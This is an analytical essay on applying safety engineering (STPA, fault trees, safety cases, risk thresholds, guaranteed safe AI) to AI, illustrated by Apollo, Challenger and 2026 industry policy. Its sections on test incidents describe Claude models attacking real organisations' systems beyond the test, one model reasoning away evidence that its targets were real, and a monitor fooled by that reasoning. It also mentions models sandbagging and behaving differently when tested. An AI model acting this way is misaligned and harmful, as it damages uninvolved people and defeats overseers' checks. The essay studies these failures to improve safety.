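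A fault tree contains only the causes that the analysts thought of and considered realistic. Analysts using either of these methods also look mainly for things that fail, but some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. A part can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the MAX. Nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

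Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control, and it has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts name the outcomes people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard, turned around, gives a safety constraint, which is a condition that the system must always meet.
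2. **The control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
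4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller may have a false belief about the thing it controls, for instance, or two controllers may each assume that the other has acted.

STPA doesn't need a large team, despite its reputation for being slow. Mylius reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers made that judgement in hindsight about their own work, but it suggests that the effort was worthwhile.

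### What NASA did for Apollo

NASA did much of what Tegmark's comparison with the Moon landings suggests, working out the dangers beforehand and removing them. Rice (1975), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes fault trees for the most complicated systems, checks of the wiring for unintended electrical paths, and a formal hazard analysis before every mission. Before Apollo 9, the first flight on which an Apollo astronaut left the spacecraft, safety staff listed ten hazards of the most serious kind, such as the astronaut tearing his suit against the spacecraft or becoming detached from it. They examined each hazard and judged it improbable, and none of the ten occurred.

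But much of this system was new. In the programme's early years, the safety office at NASA's centre for crewed flight had a small staff that could only advise. It did not grow as fast as the programme, and it lost track of the hardware. NASA reorganised the office after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967.

The Apollo 1 fire broke out during a rehearsal on the launch pad, with the crew sealed in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, an extract from a Senate committee's report, says that neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised the test as hazardous. No fire or medical teams were standing by, and rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches. The only explanation the committee could find was that officials believed they had removed every ignition source, without which a fire cannot start even when fuel and oxygen are present.

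In a fault tree, these three conditions would sit under an AND gate. Two were already met, since the cabin contained oxygen and plenty of flammable material, so the absence of a spark was the astronauts' only layer of protection. People had written a good deal about the danger of fire in pure oxygen, but the committee concluded that NASA's long run of successful tests had made the agency complacent.

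According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, the head of the company that built the spacecraft called the high-pressure oxygen and the locked cabin the biggest mistake. Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launch.

#### The numbers NASA didn't want

NASA also tried to calculate the risk but gave up. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, one analysis put the chance of a successful mission below 5%. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. NASA's guide to risk assessment, by Stamatelatos and colleagues, introduces a similar story with "legend has it", so some details may be exaggerated. But Stamatelatos and colleagues also say that an unacceptably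 low estimate put NASA off such calculations until 1986, and that the agency relied until then on FMEA and other non-numerical methods.

The estimate was badly wrong for Apollo as it eventually flew, though it may have been more accurate for the early designs. Six of seven attempted landings succeeded, and every crew that launched came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

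Doing without numbers led to a worse error in the other direction. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two crews died. In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman pointed out that establishing a figure as low as the managers' would have taken an enormous number of flights. Engineers had warned of the specific danger before the launch and managers overruled them, so Jones goes too far in blaming Challenger on NASA's decision during Apollo to stop calculating risks. But realistic figures would probably have made the shuttle's design harder to defend.

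The other serious accident of the Apollo years was harder to foresee. In 1970 an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon. Workers on the ground had run the tank's heater switches at too high a voltage, which fused them shut. The tank then overheated, which damaged the insulation on its wiring, and a short circuit in flight caused the explosion. The crew survived by moving into the lunar module, which planners had considered using as a lifeboat years earlier.

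NASA found many of Apollo's hazards in time, but it built the organisation that found them only after three people had died in a fire during a test whose dangers were already well documented. NASA could correct its mistakes because the fire happened on the ground and did not end the programme. Apollo is therefore good evidence that engineers can find most hazards before they use a machine, though they may need to learn from accidents first.

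### From spacecraft to AI

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark divides technical work on AI safety into four areas:

- **Verification** means checking that engineers built the system right, so that it does what its specification requires.
- **Validation** means checking that they built the right system, so that meeting the specification gives people what they need.
- **Security** means protecting the system against people who deliberately attack or misuse it.
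- **Control** means making sure that people can supervise the system, and correct or stop it if necessary.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that American health services used to identify patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure had introduced it.

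The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was one of the first to argue for AI safety as a branch of engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he criticised attempts to enable machines to make ethical decisions and proposed a science of safety engineering for intelligent machines instead. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. The recent studies that apply STPA to AI aim for much less.

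Mylius found that the safety plans of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. To show what a systematic method would add, Mylius analysed an imaginary company that uses an untrusted AI agent to help with research and fears that the agent will leak the company's secrets. One unsafe control action was that staff might be slow to shut the agent down. A cause was the pressure to keep the research going, which the writers of the shutdown procedure had not allowed for. Analysts who studied only the model would never find this cause, because it concerns the staff.

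The study shows that STPA can uncover such causes, but not how often other methods would miss them. Mylius worked from a published outline of a safety argument, without access to a company's real systems, and no second team analysed the same case with a different method. Mylius recommends that companies try STPA on one threat and record the resources it takes and what it finds.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. The prompts cover the parts of a simple control loop, including the controller's beliefs, the sensors that inform it and the delays between them. Barrett and colleagues argue that older methods suit machines whose behaviour is mostly fixed, whereas AI systems can learn and develop new abilities. But their analysis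 leaves out systems with no single controller, groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, and the self-improvement that worried Good.

AI may be able to do some of this work. Mylius thinks that STPA makes this easier because it breaks the analysis into small tasks that people can check. Any AI tool used this way also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to look for hazards. The dangers it identifies include the tool sending out a report with unresolved errors and someone tampering with the description of a system to steer the analysis.

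Kroll and colleagues think AI badly needs safety engineering but disagree with Tegmark about its purpose. They reject the idea that AI is so different from other technology that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They say people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act because of deadlines, money or a culture where nobody wanted bad news. They also reject the study of disasters caused by hypothetical future machines, because risk comes from how parts and people interact in a real system. This objection is a serious problem for Tegmark, since nobody can draw the control structure of a superintelligence that does not exist. It is less of a problem for the weaker systems that come first, and AI companies' tests of those systems have already caused accidents.

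### When Anthropic's tests reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, built by an outside company, the model had to retrieve secret information from a machine on a fictional network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the test environment wrongly.

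Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It found the fourth incident, from January, in a batch of records that the first search had missed. None of the victims it reached after the first search had noticed anything.

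These facts fit into the four stages of STPA. The loss to avoid is harm to people not involved in the test. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach computers outside the exercise. The safety constraint is that the model must never be able to reach those computers.

The control structure has several levels. Anthropic writes the model's instructions and decides which safeguards to switch on. Its partner builds the test environment, which limits what the model can reach. The model acts on the machines inside that environment. Feedback comes from records of the model's writing, actions and network traffic.

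The third stage gives at least one unsafe control action of each kind. The last column shows the remedies in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026.

| Control action | How it was unsafe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the environment | Nobody did it | Check the seal before every test |
| Instructing the model | The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, and did not say which systems were off limits | Give orders ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions, and list the permitted targets |
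| Stopping the test | Staff found out weeks or months too late | Monitor tests as they run, and end any that go out of bounds |
| Letting the test run | Runs went on for 10 to 34 hours, in some cases after the model had failed to reach its intended target | Confirm beforehand that the task is possible |

An analyst might also ask whether the model had a way to stop. In the January incident it apparently did not, since Anthropic says the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

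The fourth stage concerns causes. The main one was that Anthropic and its partner, having misunderstood each other, both wrongly believed the environment was sealed. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure their full ability and thought the sealed environment made this safe. By its own account, it was largely relying on a single layer of defence. This resembles the shared software in the fault tree, because the same mistake left the environment unsealed and made other safeguards seem unnecessary.

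#### What the models believed

The model is also a controller, so an analyst has to ask what it believed. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

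In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*.

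Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company with the same name as the fictional target was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This looked encouraging in July, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack.

This analysis is easy in hindsight, so it is fairer to ask what a team would have found in January. It would almost certainly have found the unsealed environment, which directly violates the first safety constraint, and probably the missing monitoring too. It might not have predicted that a model would reason its way into dismissing the evidence in front of it, although Anthropic had already described milder forms of this behaviour in reports on earlier models. As with the Apollo fire, people had written down the danger but had not connected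 it with the test they were about to run.

### Where the methods break down

All three methods were made for systems that people designed, and a trained model differs in ways that affect each method. The handbook's analysts knew from experience how amplifiers fail, but nobody has a similar list of failures for a language model, or a full specification to verify it against.

STPA suffers less from this problem because analysts can treat the model as a controller that might give any order available to it, and ask which orders would be dangerous without knowing why the model would give them. A team could have required a sealed environment without any theory of biased reasoning. This works well when the model has a short list of permitted actions, such as approving or refusing a payment. It works less well for an agent that can write and run any program, because the possible orders are endless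 and analysts can state only broad constraints on what the agent can reach.

Another problem is that a more capable model may find channels missing from the analyst's diagram of how the parts of a system affect each other. For example, OpenAI had not planned for its agents to send each other messages, so an accurate diagram of its test would have had no line between them. Companies can respond by repeating the analysis for each new model and assuming that the model can do more than anyone has yet seen. But a team that assumes unlimited ability will find every safeguard inadequate and won't learn which one to improve. New safeguards also add complexity, and Singhal, following Perrow, warns that each one can open new routes to the accidents it was supposed to prevent.

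The last difficulty is that models behave differently in tests than in real use. This includes models that behave well until a test is over, but also cases like that of Anthropic's models, which did real damage in what they said was only a test.

Anthropic ran into the same gap when it tried to measure its own progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

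Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. One would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The same bad argument defeated both the model's judgement and the monitor, although they would look like separate safeguards in a fault tree.

The best response is to choose safeguards that don't depend on what the model believes. A sealed network works whether or not the model thinks it is in a simulation, and so does a monitor that checks the model's actions and ignores its explanations. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably, although it built them with the incidents in mind. Researchers can also change one piece of evidence at a time, as Anthropic did, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as its stated reasons would predict.

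Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether these methods would work for superintelligence, and say that there can be no evidence yet. STPA assumes that some controller can enforce the safety constraints, but supervisors might be unable to enforce any on a machine far more capable than they are. Analysts could still use the method before anyone built such a machine, by listing the constraints it would have to obey and asking who would enforce each one. If nobody could enforce one of them, that would be a reason not to build the machine yet.

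## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and showing that it is met

Hazard analysis never reduces the risk of a useful machine to zero, so someone has to decide how much risk people should accept. A *risk threshold* is a level of risk above which nobody may build or use a system. Regulators of older industries have used thresholds for decades, and some have expressed them as numbers.

### Limits in other industries

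The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living near a reactor already face from other accidents. When the NRC adopted this goal in 1986, it put an American's risk of dying in an accident at roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, so the limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major accidents, explains that a risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable"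 (ALARP).

That phrase has a legal meaning that goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a rockfall. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A company would probably have to spend £3 million on a precaution that would prevent £2 million of harm, but it could refuse to spend £100 million. So a company can't stop reducing risk as soon as it gets below the upper limit.

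The limits came partly from the risks people already tolerated. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE based its limit for workers on the risks of mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, which makes it look lenient for an oil or gas plant. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the actual yearly risk for a British worker below 1 in 100,000. A regulator setting a limit for superintelligence would have no such record to start from.

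### When one accident could kill everyone

HSE's three bands describe one person's risk, so they are misleading when a single event could kill everybody. A one-in-a-million chance each year that all eight billion people die together amounts to 8,000 deaths a year on average, although the probability sounds negligible. That is about as many deaths as if an air crash killed 300 people every two weeks.

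| Yearly risk to each person | How HSE would class it | Average deaths a year if everyone dies together | Chance of it happening within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | 8 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | 800,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | 8,000 | 0.01% |

HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims: it regards an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit works out to an average of one death per century. Applying the same average to an accident that killed all eight billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE meant its figure for single industrial sites. No test could show that an AI system met a limit as low as 1 in 800 billion, so requiring it would in effect ban the technology.

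These limits also leave out what people could gain. In Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction, which includes the gains, a risk of 1% a year for several years was acceptable. That is billions of times higher than these limits, so the choice of method affects the result far more than the precision of the figures does.

### Safety cases

Once there is a threshold, the developer has to show that its system meets it. Many industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A very short safety case for an AI model might look like this:

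- **Claim:** The model cannot give an amateur much help in breaking into well-defended computers.
- **Argument:** A break-in requires someone to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and avoid detection. A model that fails at easy versions of these steps will fail at the hard ones.
- **Evidence:** Skilled testers gave the model easy versions of all three, with good tools and many attempts, and it failed.

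A sceptic could object that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, that the model failed on purpose, or that there are other ways to break in. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method for estimating how much confidence a safety case deserves given such doubts.

The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of doing harm stops working as models improve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. The makers of the best models can no longer use this argument, so they have to argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model would not try to.

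Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what the last of these arguments would require. They imagined a company using an AI agent somewhat better than its human researchers, which might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates, in which one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and people judge. The safety case then rests on four claims:

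1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the company uses the agent.
4. The company can tolerate that many bad answers.

Nobody can yet establish the first claim, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. The second could fail if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find. Buhl and colleagues say that no one can make a strong argument from their sketch today. The sketch also applies only where a few bad actions do little damage. To limit the damage, the agent in the sketch is kept in an offline data centre and reset after each run, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly thought their test environments were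 sealed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly found that companies could already write rudimentary safety cases but would probably need major research breakthroughs to write them for future systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional method relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. Britain's AI Security Institute still thinks it crucial to begin, because sketches of safety cases reveal which research is missing while there is time to do it (*Safety cases at AISI*). Tegmark gives the same reason for starting early.

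Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the method. In most AI safety cases, developers assess the model at release and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Passengers can trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because its test flights didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training, for instance by deciding which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. This is good advice, but AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about what each design decision will do.

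#### A real case and its reviewers

Anthropic has published reports that come close to being real safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A further report in February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

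METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. On the most important survey question, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50%. Five employees first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant, and METR thought such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers.

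METR reached its own conclusion partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. That is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins during its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for being willing to raise the estimate, but no one can compare "low" with the NRC's one in two million.

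### Guaranteed safety

Some researchers want mathematical proof instead of an argument. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out a programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three requirements:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions would affect the world, including what people are unsure about.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are unacceptable.
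- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may instead show that the chance of a violation is below a stated figure.

Proofs like this exist for small systems. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved that certain neural networks for preventing aircraft collisions would always give sensible advice in particular situations. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A leading language model is many millions of times larger and accepts any text, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't need to verify one directly, because a powerful AI system that nobody trusts could propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof. Now that AI systems can prove famous conjectures, finding such proofs looks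 like the easiest part of this approach.

The main criticism is that a proof applies only to the world model, not to the world. To prove that an AI system would never help cause a pandemic, someone would need an accurate mathematical model of human biology and behaviour. Even proofs about software can fail in this way. Engineers have proved that a small operating system called seL4 does what its specification requires, but the proof assumes that the processor behaves as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers announced that most modern processors could leak secrets through a side effect that such descriptions left out.

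Supporters reply that a world model can include uncertainty and cautious assumptions, and that people can begin with areas they understand well, such as balancing an electricity grid. A British government agency committed £59 million to the idea in 2024, with Dalrymple in charge. The approach may well make particular machines safer, but no one has yet given such a guarantee for the kind of general-purpose AI system that companies are racing to build.

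### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it. He calls this probability the *Compton constant*, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. According to a Guardian report copied in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of it igniting the atmosphere were slightly less than one in three million.

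Tegmark's own estimate of the chance that we lose control of the world to AI is about 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He and three students had studied games in which weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones. They considered a gap in ability of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. The supervisors succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. These results are discouraging, but the 90% estimate follows from them only if one assumes that the gap will be about that large, that real supervision will resemble the games, and that a single failure will be enough.

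The story about Compton is doubtful too. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported a limit of three in a million, which is nine times as high as the Guardian's figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability. The 1946 technical report on the question concludes that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The physicists had an argument that the disaster could not happen, and Compton or Buck seems to have turned that argument into a probability.

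Even a sound method leaves the chance that someone has made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in 2010 that for very small risks this can outweigh the calculated figure:

total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at three in a million, but one such calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if this one does. The total risk is then about 13 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. The bomb designers later made such a mistake. In 1954 they expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

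Estimates for AI have much weaker foundations. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a probability should guide policy only if it comes from a record of similar events, a theory like those in physics, or forecasters with a good record on similar questions, and that AI extinction risk has none of these. Tegmark's estimate is 90%, while LeCun has no concerns, and there is no agreed way to show which of them is wrong.

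Tegmark replies that it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it", and hopes that if several of them agreed on a figure, governments would feel pressure to act. Making companies write down their assumptions would be useful even if nobody believed the result. But a company that chooses its own assumptions can calculate whatever figure it needs, as NASA's managers did for the space shuttle.

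### What companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how much risk it poses. One applies to models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Another applies to models that could replace all of the company's researchers, or that double the pace of AI progress. When a model crosses any of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model won't lead to catastrophe.

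Anthropic no longer promises to follow these recommendations whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with public goals and regular reports. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still says it will delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make the argument that the risk is acceptable.

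*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if Anthropic can't keep such a promise, no other company has a reason to make one. Both points are right, so the episode is a good argument for outside rules. Anthropic agrees that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

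The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. It criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from executives, had the power to stop a release.

#### The AI Safety Index

These findings come from the institute's fourth Index, published in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

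| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Tegmark chairs the institute, which chose the panel, and some panellists, including Russell, have long shared his worries. A panel of sceptics might have given little weight to existential safety. The grades also depend on what companies disclose, and the institute can't check whether those disclosures are true. One of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems in January, but no one, including Anthropic, had noticed by the time of the grading, so the company still came first. The ranking is probably a fair guide to which companies explain their precautions best,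 but less reliable on how well those precautions work.

### What the law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of what companies used to do voluntarily. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers) describes the California and New York laws, and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers Illinois.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
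- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit, which no other state does.
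- **The EU's AI Act** requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Next Web (August 2026), in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", reports that the European Commission gained powers that month to evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

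None of these laws sets a numerical limit on risk. Under SB 53, a developer describes its own thresholds and must then follow what it has published. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The EU's code of practice also leaves the first judgement to companies, asking them to decide how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed if a model exceeds that level.

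### Who sets the threshold

Companies that set their own risk limits have a conflict of interest, because they collect most of the profit while everyone shares the danger. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure includes outcomes other than extinction, but no nuclear power regulator would let a company take a risk anywhere near that high.

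The US government has begun to intervene, though without a public standard. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House later announced a framework for evaluating such models but, as Hiscott and colleagues reported in August, decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what level of risk the government accepts or whether it treats companies equally, although it may be sensible to keep the details of tests for dangerous abilities secret.

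HSE's limits came from a more open process, a long public inquiry into a nuclear power station at Sizewell. The inquiry's inspector recommended that HSE publish its views on tolerable risk so that people could debate them. A similar inquiry for AI would be slow, but it could begin with what risk the public would accept, which doesn't depend on any particular model.

#### Whether rules protect the largest companies

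In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would keep out competitors and open models. Regulation could have this effect because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules.

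New York's revenue limit exempts smaller developers, which answers much of the objection that safety rules favour large companies. Anthropic's policy also recommends exempting smaller developers. But the limit leaves a gap, because a small company might build a dangerous model. The objection is much stronger against licences, which can keep a competitor out altogether, than against a duty to publish a framework. Independent audits fall in between, and their effect on competition will depend on whether there are enough qualified auditors by 2028 to keep audit prices down.

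#### Whether they create false confidence

A safety case can make people less careful. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had left many hazards unresolved. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They also note that Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators, has criticised AI safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

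The Nimrod review recommended keeping such documents but making them shorter, focusing them on the risks, and having people willing to challenge them. METR provided such a challenge to Anthropic when it rejected the survey, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when its most capable models are involved and the published report leaves out important information. But METR had agreed to let Anthropic veto publication of its review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not done so.

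## Describing the futures to choose among

Even after people agree on how much risk to accept, they still have to decide what they would accept it for. A small chance of disaster might be worth taking for a cure for cancer but not for better advertising. Tegmark writes that if aliens with far better technology arrived tomorrow, it would make sense to ask what will happen, because people would have no influence over it. Since people will build advanced AI themselves, he thinks they should ask what should happen and describe some answers.

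His case for positive pictures rests partly on the career advice he gives students and partly on Brynjolfsson's point about cooperation. A better shared future makes cooperation easier by reducing the trust it requires. Suppose two AI developers can each either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4, and if both race, each gains 2. If only one holds back, it gains nothing and its rival gains 3. A developer should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Now suppose someone convinces both that holding back for a careful joint project would bring each 8 instead of 4. Each then needs to be only about 29% confident that the other will hold back.

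These numbers are invented, and they favor the argument. If a developer that raced alone gained 10, racing would be the better choice whatever its rival did, even though it could gain 8 by cooperating. A shared picture of the future helps people who would cooperate if they trusted each other, but it won't stop someone who gains more by cheating.

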